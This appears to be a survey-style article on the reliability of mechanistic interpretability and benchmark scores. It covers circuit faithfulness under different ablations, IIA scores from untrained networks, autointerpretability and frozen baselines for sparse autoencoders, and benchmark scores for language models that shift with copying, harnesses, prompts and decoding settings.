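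In the original comparison, the best methods overall used gradients to estimate how much each connection matters. Measuring each connection's effect exactly takes far longer and was not reliably better. For IOI, exact measurement gave a CMD of 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5, where random circuits score 0.72. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, or that connections that matter little individually may matter together. In the 2025 competition, a method that scores whole paths also had a much higher CMD in Qwen-2.5 (0.57) than in GPT-2 small (0.02). Much of the research on this task uses GPT-2 small, and these results suggest that a method's success in that model may not carry over to others.

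Matching the procedure also affected which methods did well. Edge attribution patching had a CMD of 0.03 for IOI in GPT-2 small when it used counterfactual activations to find circuits, but 0.29 when it used average activations. Mueller and colleagues expected this, because MIB also scores circuits with counterfactual activations. The counterfactual version predicts MIB's own test better, but a benchmark that scored circuits with average activations might have favoured the other version.

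By the end of the competition, there was little room for improvement on this task. Three submitted methods had a CMD of 0.02, matching exact measurement in the original results. The published scores have no margins of error, so a difference of 0.01 between methods may not reflect a real difference in performance. There was more room for improvement on a set of hard science questions, where the best of the original methods had a CMD of 0.18.

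### What MIB leaves unmatched

MIB matches methods within a model better than it matches models with one another. Four differences remain:

- **Accuracy.** On IOI, the models range from 71 per cent (Llama-3.1) to 99 per cent (Qwen-2.5). Arad and colleagues say they use only pairs of model and task with at least 75 per cent accuracy, yet their results include Llama-3.1 on IOI. A different way of scoring the answers may explain this.
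- **Reading of numbers.** Llama-3.1 reads a number such as 47 as one unit, while Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 read it digit by digit. The arithmetic circuits therefore come only from Llama-3.1.
- **Methods.** Some methods need too much time or memory for the larger models, so they have scores only for the small ones.
- **Inputs.** In the tests of internal variables, Mueller and colleagues dropped every example where the model got the original or a counterfactual prompt wrong. Each model is then tested on its own selection. Llama-3.1 gets 96 per cent of additions right and Gemma-2 65 per cent, so Gemma-2's selection is smaller and probably easier.

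One model could score higher than another for any of these reasons, or because its mechanism is easier to find.

### Perfect IIA in untrained models

The tests of internal variables use IIA for most tasks. IIA scores depend on how flexible the map is, much as circuit scores depend on the ablation. In the 2025 competition, one team improved on the earlier scores with methods that included non-linear maps. There is reason to be careful about such gains, because Sutter and colleagues obtained perfect IIA from language models with random weights.

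Part of their argument is a mathematical proof that some map will align any network perfectly with any hypothesis, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
2. Every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
3. At every layer, some set of activations would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough components, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the hypothesis.
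5. The network does the task correctly.

The proof works because the layer preserves the whole input, so a flexible enough map can compute the answer itself and then set the activations that make the network output it. The network contributes little beyond storing the input and turning those activations into an output.

The fifth assumption excludes untrained networks, so the evidence about them comes from experiments. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and a hypothesis with one internal variable, the order of the names in the sentence. They trained non-linear maps to find this variable and got perfect scores in untrained models of every size. In the largest model, an eight-layer map scored close to 100 per cent throughout the model's training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps.

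The result has limits. Maps restricted to rotations and similar linear operations came close to perfect alignment only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in line with its accuracy. Non-linear maps did not fit every hypothesis either. In a simpler task about whether pairs of items are equal, one hypothesis stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to a map that was still too small. The proof also does not establish whether researchers can learn the right map from limited data or whether it will work on new inputs. In the experiments, the maps worked on held-out examples, but these had the same form as the training examples.

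For the eight-layer map, the floor and the ceiling for IIA on this task are both about 100 per cent, so no score could show that a model has learned the hypothesised mechanism. Linear maps leave a gap between the scores of trained and untrained models, but using them assumes that the model stores information linearly. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be.

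### Unreliable scores or different questions

Miller and colleagues prefer to interpret the differences in faithfulness scores as evidence that each ablation method measures something different, rather than that the scores are unreliable and 87 percent could as easily have been 22 or 150. Under zero ablation, a circuit has to include the components that determine that the next word should be a name. When ablation instead replaces activations with their averages over three-name prompts, the circuit only has to choose the name. Both measurements are reasonable, and there is no reason to expect them to give the same score.

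They support this with a tiny network built by hand, so its workings are known exactly. It reports what proportion of the letters so far are "x". One connection carries only the positions of the letters, which are the same for every input. Setting this connection's activation to zero makes the network fail, so under zero ablation it belongs in the circuit, but replacing the activation with one from another input changes nothing, so under that test it doesn't belong. An earlier study had defined the correct circuit by zero ablation but searched for it with activations from other inputs, and its three search methods seemed to do poorly. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for the definition and the search, and applied it to edges throughout, all three methods found exactly the correct circuit.

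This accounts well for the effects of replacing edges, changing the replacement value or ablating at all positions, since each changes what the circuit has to do. It also explains the effect of name order, since the two orders are different inputs. It does not account for the effect of the number of three-name prompts. Faithfulness with averages from exactly seven prompts per template is of no interest in itself, and a score that keeps rising as prompts are added is an imprecise estimate of the value it would reach with many. Averaging the ratios is also hard to defend as a separate question. It seems meant to measure how well the circuit does on a typical prompt, but a few extreme prompts can determine the average, so a median would be better.

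The second reading also requires researchers to state their question before choosing an ablation, which many have not done. If they choose the ablation after seeing several scores, they can always find a question on which their circuit scores well. Miller and colleagues recommend that the test match the claim, so that a circuit described as a set of connections is tested by ablating connections. By that standard, the 87 per cent is evidence only that these 26 heads, with all the connections among them and all the MLPs, can do most of the task. The specific connections in Wang and colleagues' diagram need a separate test.

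## Scores for sparse autoencoder features

Scores for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) depend on the measurement procedure, just as the IOI circuit's faithfulness moved far from its published value when the ablation changed. For autointerpretability, the procedure includes the language models that write and judge descriptions. These scores also have a high floor, because latents from untrained networks, or from SAEs that researchers deliberately kept from learning much, can score nearly as well as latents from fully trained ones.

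### From a latent to a score

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, computed an autointerpretability score as follows:

1. They picked 200 latents at random from an SAE, leaving out any that were almost never active.
2. For each latent, they collected up to 15 passages on which it was most active and had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, write a short description, such as "math expressions".
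3. They built a test set of 100 passages. The latent was active on 50 of them, at various strengths, and inactive on the other 50.
4. They gave a separate copy of GPT-4o-mini the description, but not the activations, and had it predict which passages activate the latent.
5. The latent's score was the share of correct predictions, and the SAE's score was the average over its latents.

This is a form of detection. van der Ben and colleagues compared detection with the three other variants:

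| Variant | What the scoring model judges | How the score is computed | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Every word | Correlation with the real activations | 0 |
| Detection | Whole passages | AUC | 0.5 |
| Fuzzing | Marked words | AUC | 0.5 |
| Purity | Whole passages, rated from 0 to 2 for fit | Average precision, with passages ranked by activation | The share of passages that fit |

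AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a random positive example gets a higher prediction than a random negative one. Average precision is high if the passages that fit the description have the strongest activations. Its chance level depends on the test set, so a purity of 0.6 could be good or bad.

Detection scores from different papers may not be comparable either. Korznikov and colleagues included passages that activate the latent only weakly, while van der Ben and colleagues used the passages that activate it most strongly, which should be easier to tell apart from random text.

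### How much the pipeline matters

van der Ben and colleagues measured how much these scores depend on the pipeline, which is everything that happens between choosing a latent and scoring it. They used SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with about 250 latents in most experiments, and varied four choices:

- **Corpus:** the Pile (a large mixed collection that matches the SAEs' training text), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia or computer code from GitHub.
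- **Draw:** which activating passages they happened to sample from a corpus.
- **Explainer:** whether Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini wrote the description.
- **Paraphrase:** how they worded the description.

Gemini Flash did the scoring throughout. To measure how well latents kept their scores when one of these choices changed, they used the intraclass correlation (ICC):

ICC = variance between latents ÷ (variance between latents + variance within latents)

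The variance within latents is how much the same latent's score changes from one condition to another. An ICC of 1 means that every latent keeps its score. An ICC of 0 means that a latent's score under one condition is no guide to its score under another. By the convention that van der Ben and colleagues follow, values below 0.5 are poor and values of at least 0.75 are good. These are the results for Pythia-160M:

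| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.028 | 0.151 | 0.076 | 0.122 |
| Draw | −0.021 | 0.178 | 0.349 | −0.010 |
| Explainer | 0.568 | 0.747 | 0.295 | 0.480 |
| Paraphrase | 0.860 | 0.824 | 0.240 | 0.650 |

The negative values are estimates of a quantity close to zero. Simulation and detection are reliable when only the wording of the description changes, but no variant is reliable when the passages change. Fuzzing is unreliable even across paraphrases, so its scores may depend on the wording of a description as well as its meaning.

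The 0.028 for simulation across corpora doesn't necessarily mean that the scores are wrong. van der Ben and colleagues point out that a latent may be specialised. If it responds to legal language, for instance, it could have a clear meaning in one corpus and hardly ever be active in another. They doubt that this explains everything, because scores also changed between the Pile and C4, which they regard as similar. (The Pile also contains academic papers and code, so some specialisation is still possible.)

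The draws are better evidence of noise because they come from a single corpus. Changing the corpus also changes the passages, so simulation, with an ICC of about zero across draws, was very unlikely to have a high ICC across corpora. For fuzzing, the ICC drops from 0.349 across draws to 0.076 across corpora, which suggests that the corpus has an additional effect. For Apertus-8B, however, detection has a higher ICC across corpora (0.414) than across draws (0.071), so differences between the experiments, such as which latents they included, may also affect these values.

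### Stable averages and unstable rankings

An SAE's average score can stay the same while the ranking of its latents changes. If latent A scores 0.9 on one draw and 0.5 on the next, and latent B does the reverse, the average is 0.7 both times but the better latent is different. On Pythia-160M, average detection scores stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across the four corpora. Average simulation scores were less stable, ranging from 0.567 to 0.705.

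Van der Ben and colleagues compared rankings by taking the ten best latents under each condition and dividing the overlap by the overlap expected from chance. For simulation, the overlap between the Pile and C4 was 0.68 times chance. Two random lists of ten from 250 latents share 0.4 latents on average, so overlap near chance usually means that the lists have one latent in common or none. Researchers who pick the ten best latents from a single draw, perhaps to steer a model's behaviour, are therefore choosing largely by luck. The overlap across paraphrases was much higher, at more than 40 times chance for simulation and detection on Apertus-8B.

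Averaging over several draws helps if a single draw carries some information. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result about the reliability of tests, the reliability of an average over n draws is

n × ICC ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ICC)

For Pythia-160M, detection would need 14 draws to reach 0.75, and fuzzing would need 6. The formula gives no sufficient number of draws for simulation or purity, because their ICC is not above zero.

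van der Ben and colleagues also split the variance of the scores between the pipeline and the architecture, which is the type of SAE. The four pipeline choices together accounted for more variance than architecture for every variant and both models. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the draw alone accounted for 59 per cent and architecture for less than 7 per cent. Architecture's largest share was 11 per cent, for detection on Apertus-8B, where the corpus accounted for 50 per cent. They conclude that differences between architectures in separate papers may really be differences between pipelines.

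It may still be possible to tell architectures apart, because comparisons average scores over many latents, which partly cancels out the random variation from sampling. With the pipeline fixed, the largest difference between two architectures on Pythia-160M was 0.44 standard deviations, in simulation scores. With 100 to 250 latents per SAE, the standard error would be roughly 0.09 to 0.14, so this difference is probably not due to which latents were sampled. But the same two architectures differed by only 0.01 standard deviations in fuzzing and 0.10 in purity, so the choice of scoring variant could determine which architecture looks better. If two papers use different corpora, testing more latents will not remove the resulting shift in average scores.

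The shares of variance are approximate because the experiments did not cover every combination of choices. They also come from only one scoring model and one layer of each language model. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend that researchers compare architectures only after repeating the evaluation on several draws and checking that the ICC is at least 0.5 and that the overlap between the best latents is at least twice that expected by chance. They also ask researchers to report the corpus, the sampling method, the number of draws and the explainer.

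### Where to ablate a latent

Researchers can also score a latent without describing it, by ablating it and measuring how much the model's predictions change. If the latent has activation a and direction d, ablating it means subtracting a × d from the model's activations at one token (a word or part of a word). The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the ablation.

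A latent is usually active at many tokens, and researchers tend to ablate it where its activation is highest. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, points out that which token this is depends on the SAE. Two SAEs may contain nearly the same latent but activate it most strongly at different tokens, in which case comparing the two scores means comparing ablations at different places in the text.

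Noël checked this on six dictionaries Google released for Gemma-2-2B, matching latents that point in similar directions. The matched latents had their highest activation at the same token in 30 to 48 per cent of cases, depending on the pair of dictionaries. For latents that were almost identical in two dictionaries, the figure rose to only about 60 per cent.

Released dictionaries differ in many ways at once, so Noël also trained six new ones for each of two models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-3-1B. All six started from the same random values, so that a given latent would correspond to the same latent in the others, and each saw the same 12 million tokens of text. One had ordinary training. The others each changed one thing:

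- Two kept their latents' directions close to the random starting values, one more strictly than the other.
- One had a learning rate ten times lower.
- One allowed 41 active latents at a time instead of 82.
- One saw the training text in a different order.

On average, two of these dictionaries gave the same token for 13.9 per cent of latents in Gemma-2-2B and 11.3 per cent in Gemma-3-1B. Choosing at random among the tokens where each latent is active would give 3.5 per cent agreement in Gemma-2-2B. Agreement is therefore well above chance but far too low for a like-for-like comparison. It fell as Noël used more text, because there were more tokens to choose from.

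Noël then measured the latent-by-dictionary variance, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from dictionaries disagreeing about particular latents. It would be high if one dictionary gave latent X a large effect and latent Y a small one while another did the opposite. It would be zero if one dictionary merely gave larger effects for all latents. Measuring every dictionary at the same tokens removed most of it:

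| Model | Latents compared | Each dictionary's own tokens | Shared tokens | Shared tokens, less selective rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 93 | 7.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 53 | 11.9% | 2.4% | 6.3% |

The main rule for shared tokens favours those where the latent is strongly active in all six dictionaries, which could make the dictionaries look more alike than they are. Noël therefore tried a rule that requires only some activation in each. More than half of the variance in Gemma-3-1B remained under that rule. The method sets negative estimates to zero, so the 0.0 per cent means the variance was too small to detect.

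The comparison also leaves out latents that are not active at a common token in all six dictionaries. With those latents included and each dictionary using its own tokens, the latent-by-dictionary variance was 18.4 per cent in Gemma-2-2B and 24.8 per cent in Gemma-3-1B. The excluded latents have no shared-token result, so it isn't clear how much of their disagreement comes from the choice of token.

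The result comes from one author, Noël, and two models in the same family. The shared initialisation also limits it, because it makes the dictionaries more alike than those researchers normally compare. Noël therefore expects more disagreement in ordinary comparisons. Sharing tokens might also fix less of the disagreement when starting values differ. Still, the correction was large enough for Noël to withdraw an earlier conclusion that a latent's causal importance is not a property of the latent.

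Using a shared token makes two dictionaries comparable, but a score from one token may be a poor estimate of a latent's typical effect. Differences between tokens for the same latent accounted for 67.4 per cent of the variance. A token's place in the text and the strength of the activation explained almost none of that variance. An average over many tokens would therefore be a better estimate.

### Latents from untrained networks

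A reliable score can still have a high baseline. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. As a control, they also replaced every token with fresh random noise, so that two occurrences of the same word looked unrelated.

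For the largest model, fuzzing scores were similar for trained and random networks, while the control was close to chance (0.5). The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smaller models. This fits an earlier finding, which Heap and colleagues cite, that autointerpretability scores clearly separated trained single-layer networks from random ones.

The scores are probably high because a random network still turns each word into a consistent pattern of activations. An SAE can pick out these patterns, and a latent that responds to one word is easy to describe. One latent from an untrained network responded to "trainers" and another to "papers", while one from the trained network responded to phrases about economic development.

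Heap and colleagues captured part of this difference by measuring how widely each latent's activation spread across different words. The spread increased in later layers of the trained networks but not in the random ones, where it was generally lower. The trained networks also had latents that responded to many different words but were still easy to describe. The SAEs therefore found different kinds of latents in trained and random networks, although the average scores did not show this.

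### Dictionaries with frozen parts

Korznikov and colleagues asked how much of a score depends on what the SAE learns rather than on the network. They used a trained network and restricted what the SAE could learn. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each latent is active, and a decoder, which gives each latent a direction. In one baseline they froze the decoder at random directions, and in another they froze the encoder at random values. In a third, the "soft-frozen" decoder, they let the directions change but kept each one's cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or higher.

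Korznikov and colleagues took two of their tests from SAEBench, a widely used collection of tests for SAEs that also covers reconstruction and autointerpretability:

- **Sparse probing** finds the latent that best separates texts with and without some property, such as positive sentiment, and measures how accurately that latent alone classifies them.
- **Causal editing** tries to change one fact about a subject while leaving others alone. For example, it replaces some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", so that the model places Paris in Japan but still says that its people speak French. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the rest.

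These are average results for one type of SAE, BatchTopK, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

| Score | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| Sparse probing | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Causal editing | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |

The paper's most striking comparison is in causal editing, where the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 and the trained SAE scored 0.72. For autointerpretability, the abstract gives 0.87 for the baseline and 0.90 for the trained SAE. For sparse probing, it gives 0.69 for the frozen decoder and 0.72 for the trained SAE. No single baseline does best on every score, since the soft-frozen decoder is weaker at sparse probing and the frozen decoder is much weaker at causal editing. With a frozen encoder, only about 30 per cent of latents had autointerpretability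 scores above 0.7.

Korznikov and colleagues overstate these results when they say that the baselines "match" fully trained SAEs. Over three training runs for each SAE, the fully trained version was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing, 20 of 30 on causal editing and all 30 on explained variance. The baselines do show that chance is the wrong reference value for some scores. A sparse-probing score of 0.72 is well above chance (0.5), but only 0.03 above the score of an SAE with random directions (0.69).

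In causal editing, an edit that changes nothing fails on the target fact but preserves all the others, so it should score about 0.5. The frozen decoder scored 0.554, only slightly better. At a later layer of Gemma-2-2B and in Llama-3-8B, even fully trained SAEs scored 0.51 to 0.53. The baselines scored close to the SAEs there, but this is weak evidence about what the SAEs had learned, because neither did much better than making no edit.

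The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen latent has almost no chance of lining up exactly with a real feature of the network, but it can move a long way towards one, and its encoder is free to learn. Causal editing fell to 0.681 when they raised the minimum similarity from 0.8 to 0.95, and was about 0.56 with completely fixed directions, so even a small amount of movement seems to help a great deal.

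They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new type of SAE, on the same data, and reporting the gap for each score separately. Separate reporting matters because the scores do not all measure the same thing, and some may be unreliable. According to Noël, David Chanin found in 2026 that two other SAEBench scores, which both ablate small sets of latents, failed three reliability checks.

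### Tests with known features

An SAE can beat a random baseline without having found the features a network uses, and nobody has a list of those features to check against. Korznikov and colleagues therefore made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four types of SAE the correct number of latents and the correct target for how many should be active.

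When all the features were equally common, three of the four types of sparse autoencoder explained about 67 per cent of the variance but found almost none of the features. A feature counted as found if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. BatchTopK, one of the three, found 3 of the 3,200 features, while the fourth type, TopK, found 99.9 per cent. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four types explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK found 43 per cent of the features and the others 7 to 9 per cent, mostly the common ones.

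Results on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated features, also show that good reconstruction does not guarantee that an SAE recovers the true features. A TopK SAE with 20 active latents and a BatchTopK SAE with 100 explained almost the same share of the variance, 0.897 and 0.891. But the average similarity between each true feature and its closest latent was 0.644 for TopK and 0.489 for BatchTopK.

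It is unclear whether TopK has the same advantage in real language models. Korznikov and colleagues think it doesn't, because TopK SAEs with frozen parts scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on Gemma-2-2B. But they also argue that these scores aren't a reliable test of whether an SAE has found real features. If so, similar scores don't show that TopK failed to find them.

Board games are a middle case, because the network is real and researchers know the position on the board. Heap and colleagues cite a study of chess in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They caution that language may be different, because many words and concepts are rare, and a random network can pass this pattern on to an SAE without having learned anything. Useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, may not be rare in the same way.

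## Benchmark scores copied from other models' reports

Reports on new language models usually compare their benchmark scores with those of other models. The developers can copy the other models' scores from earlier publications or run those models themselves. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Some or all of the comparison scores in 22 reports came from other reports, while for eight reports the developers reran the comparison models under one setup.

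According to Türkoğlu's coding of the individual reports, 19 of the 22 that copied scores also reran some of the other models, so their tables mix scores from different setups. Nine of the other ten reports apparently do not state where the comparison scores came from. A reader of such a table can't tell whether a gap between two scores comes from the models or from the way each team tested them.

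The counts are approximate. Two language models coded each report. They agreed about copying in 82 per cent of reports and about rerunning in 85 per cent, and a third model settled their disagreements. A script confirmed that every quotation the models relied on appears in the report, but no person has checked whether the models read the reports correctly. The sample also leaves out the least documented models. Türkoğlu drew it from papers linked in the documentation of a software library, as it stood on 13 November 2026, and 80 of the library's 171 model designs had no such link.

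### A report that labels its copied scores

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses copied scores openly. It describes how a team at Amazon trained the model Rufus-Air from the open-weight model GLM-4.5-Air-Base, and compares it with nine others. The team ran Rufus-Air and three of the others. The remaining six columns of the main table are in grey and contain scores from public sources. Bold type marks the best score in each row among the four models the team ran.

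An appendix gives the source of every copied score and the rules for choosing it:

1. Use the score from the model's own documentation if there is one.
2. Otherwise, use another model's report or a leaderboard, preferably one that tested several models with the same harness.
3. If the benchmark's owner has published a score for the model, use that instead.
4. Leave out any score whose benchmark version is different or unstated.

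The last rule excluded a score of 63.6 that Mistral had published for its own model on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems that changes over time. Mistral had not said which problems it used, so the table has 57.9, published by a company that said which problems it used.

The appendix also shows how much published scores for the same model can differ. Three companies report 89.5, 90.4 and 92.9 per cent for Qwen3.5 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, so the spread is about one problem. On Multi-challenge, a test of long conversations, NVIDIA reports 58.3 for GPT-OSS-120B, while the benchmark's owner reports 45.3. The owner changed the judge and 54 of the questions in February 2026, which may explain the gap.

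Copied scores often come from someone other than the model's developer. Of the 14 scores for GPT-OSS-120B, three come from its developer, OpenAI. Five come from Qwen's report, three from Solar Open's, one from NVIDIA's and two from leaderboards. Most of the column therefore consists of scores that a competitor measured or copied from another source.

Labelling the scores does not make them comparable. Tau2-Bench tests customer-service agents by having a second language model play the customer. On its retail tasks, Rufus-Air scored 85.3 with Claude Sonnet 5 as the customer. The table lists 62.6 for Qwen3.5, copied from an NVIDIA report that does not name the model playing the customer. Rufus-Air's lead is 22.7 points, but changing the customer from Claude Sonnet 4 to Claude Sonnet 5 raised GLM-4.5-Air's score on the same tasks by 23.7 points. Chang and colleagues therefore treat the six copied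 columns only as reference points.

### What changes a score while the model stays the same

Two other studies measured such effects more systematically. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine small models on mathematics problems. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. The table below shows their results alongside the agent results from Chang and colleagues.

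| What changed | Test and model | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer extraction | Cybersecurity (RedSage-Bench), Primus-Merged | 0.3 with exact matching, 80.0 with prefix matching |
| Token budget | Cybersecurity (SecEval), GPT-5.4 | 0.3 with a limit of 5 tokens, 81.4 with 16 |
| Decoding | Cybersecurity (CyberMetric), Primus-Merged | 40 points |
| Examples or step-by-step reasoning in the prompt | Cybersecurity (AthenaBench), ten models | Up to 40 points |
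| Temperature | Mathematics, nine models | Up to 15 points |
| Type of computer | Mathematics (AIME 2024), OpenRS-1.5B | Up to 8 points |
| Evaluation software | Mathematics (AIME 2024), S1.1-7B | 22.2 with one harness, 17.7 with another |
| Notes kept between research steps | Agent (BrowseComp), a version of Rufus-Air | 10.7 points lower without notes |
| Model playing the customer | Agent (Tau2-Bench retail), GLM-4.5-Air | 57.0 with Claude Sonnet 4, 80.7 with Claude Sonnet 5 |

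Most of these are the largest effects in their studies. Among the models Berriche and colleagues found to be affected, the median difference was 1.3 points between extraction rules and 7 points between prompting styles. A copied score is therefore often roughly right, but a reader who doesn't know the settings can't tell when it is badly wrong.

A benchmark score depends on how answers are extracted from free text. Exact matching rejects a correct answer followed by an explanation, while prefix matching accepts it. The score also depends on how the benchmark treats responses with no usable answer. On one task, the scoring code found a usable answer in only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 responses. Both were right, and the benchmark reported 100 per cent because it excluded the rest. Counting the rest as wrong gives 0.2 per cent. After Berriche and colleagues corrected the procedure, Gemma-4 scored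 70.9 per cent.

A prompt's wording can cause unreadable answers. CyberMetric's prompt shows the desired answer format with a placeholder for the answer. Gemma-4 copied the placeholder, and two other models mostly returned nothing. Gemma-4 scored 4.0 per cent with the original procedure and 95.2 per cent with the corrected one.

Worked examples in a prompt can show a model how to solve a problem and how to format its answer. In the AthenaBench task, the scoring code reads only the last line of each response, so a model that reasons step by step may name the right attack techniques earlier and get no credit for them. A difference in scores between prompting styles therefore doesn't reflect skill alone.

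CyberMetric's paper calls for sampling each token at random from the model's probabilities, but its released code always picks the most probable token. Switching between the two methods changed whether Primus-Merged answered correctly on 274 of the 500 questions. Someone who followed the paper would publish a very different score from someone who ran the code, and both could claim to have used the official method.

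Scores also vary when only the random seed changes. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one more right answer adds 3.3 points, and Hochlehnert and colleagues found differences of up to 15 points between runs. They recommend averaging at least ten runs. The table compares evaluation software using averages of only three runs, so noise may account for much of the difference.

An agent's harness sets which tools the model can use, how many steps it can take and what it keeps in context. On BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find online, Chang and colleagues had models take notes between rounds of research and keep only the current step in view. The copied score for Qwen3.5 comes from a harness that instead drops older tool results when the record grows too long. Qwen3.5 leads Rufus-Air by 63.8 to 37.1, but some of that gap may come from the harness, since removing the notes lowered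 the score of one version of Rufus-Air by 10.7 points.

When a language model judges the answers, the judge is part of the setup too. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that runs several such benchmarks with a judge the user chooses. Its standard prompt has the judge score each of two answers from 0 to 10, and a formula converts the difference into a probability that one answer is better. A two-point lead becomes a probability of about 0.65, whereas a judge asked only for a verdict would name a winner. Lushtaku and colleagues therefore warn that the results are not directly comparable with published leaderboards, even though the questions are the same. Companies can also update or withdraw their models without notice, and once a judge is no longer available, nobody can score a new model the way the old reference values were scored.

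### Differences between model families

Identical settings can still favor some models over others. Each family of models has its own tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. If one model averages 0.75 words per token and another 0.6, a limit of 1,000 tokens allows the first about 750 words and the second about 600. This matters most for models that reason at length, because the limit may cut them off before they answer.

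Families also differ in their chat templates, which mark where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions did best with their own template and a prompt written for mathematics, and worse with no template. Models without that training sometimes do better with the question alone. Using the same prompt format for every model would therefore favor some models over others.

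RedSage-Bench's official settings stop a model at the first line break, which is harmless if the answer comes first. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and produced a line break before finishing it, so its answers were empty. Letting it finish and removing the reasoning before scoring raised its score by 85.9 points.

The service used to run a model can also affect its score. SecEval allows five tokens per answer, but Microsoft's Azure service rejects any limit below 16 for GPT-5.4, so every request failed. The model still scored 0.3 per cent because letters in the error messages happened to match the correct options. Default reasoning settings can also differ. The score that Chang and colleagues copied for GPT-OSS-120B on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, is for the model's high-effort mode. A team that ran the model with less effort might get a lower score.

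The scoring method can reverse the ranking of two model families. A benchmark can score the answer a model writes, or it can compare the probabilities the model gives to the options. On RedSage-Bench, Gemma-4 scored 45.7 per cent with written answers and 86.6 with probabilities, while Qwen3.6 scored 85.9 and 59.2. The probability method can't be used on GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 because their providers don't release the probabilities it needs.

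To see how much such choices affect comparisons, Berriche and colleagues built a harness that standardises prompts, decoding, extraction and scoring as far as each benchmark allows. These are the results for SecBench, a multiple-choice test of security knowledge:

| Model | Original score | Standardised score | Original rank | Standardised rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.2 | 89.7 | 1 | 1 |
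| GPT-5.4 | 84.6 | 87.7 | 2 | 3 |
| Llama-3.3 | 71.4 | 82.1 | 3 | 6 |
| Primus-Nemotron | 69.6 | 84.8 | 4 | 5 |
| Foundation-Sec | 67.0 | 70.9 | 5 | 9 |
| Qwen3.6 | 62.3 | 89.1 | 6 | 2 |
| RedSage-Qwen3 | 44.3 | 80.2 | 7 | 8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 41.1 | 81.6 | 8 | 7 |
| Primus-Merged | 38.1 | 66.3 | 9 | 10 |
| Gemma-4 | 33.9 | 86.7 | 10 | 4 |

The gap between the best and worst model shrank from 51 points to 23. Gemma-4 gained almost 53 points and now scores about as well as GPT-5.4. The top three models are too close to rank because their 95 per cent intervals overlap. The audit identifies no specific fault in SecBench's prompts, decoding or extraction, so the cause of the large gains is unclear. Changing how the models generated their answers affected the ranking more than changing how the harness read those answers.

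Companies sell some models as cybersecurity specialists, but whether the scores support that claim can depend on the test procedure. Primus-Nemotron, one of the specialists, came first on the security questions of a general knowledge test with 87 per cent. After standardisation, it scored 76 per cent and came eighth, behind all six general models, the closest of which was Llama-3.3 at 81 per cent. The test has only 100 questions, so the exact ranks are uncertain, but a drop of this size would change most readers' view of the model.

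The audit's summary of these shifts needs a correction. It states that nine of the ten models, all except GPT-5.4, moved by at least three places on some benchmark. But GPT-5.4's SecEval score rose from 0.3 to 82.0 per cent, the highest of the ten, and the table of rank changes still lists it last. If it were ranked first, all ten models would have moved by at least three places on some benchmark, and the correlation between SecEval's original and standardised rankings would be about −0.5 instead of the published 0.03.

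Berriche and colleagues don't present their harness as the correct one. Standardising lowered some scores, including that of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on SecEval, which fell from 78.0 to 71.8 per cent. A common setup can suit one model better than another, which is one reason researchers disagree about who should measure the reference value.

### Who should run the baseline

The argument for copying scores is that developers know which template and temperature suit their model and want it to score well, so their figure is unlikely to be low through carelessness. But they may also choose favourable conditions and disclose few of them. For example, NVIDIA copied win rates for Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on a set of difficult open-ended prompts without naming the judge or the model that the answers had to beat.

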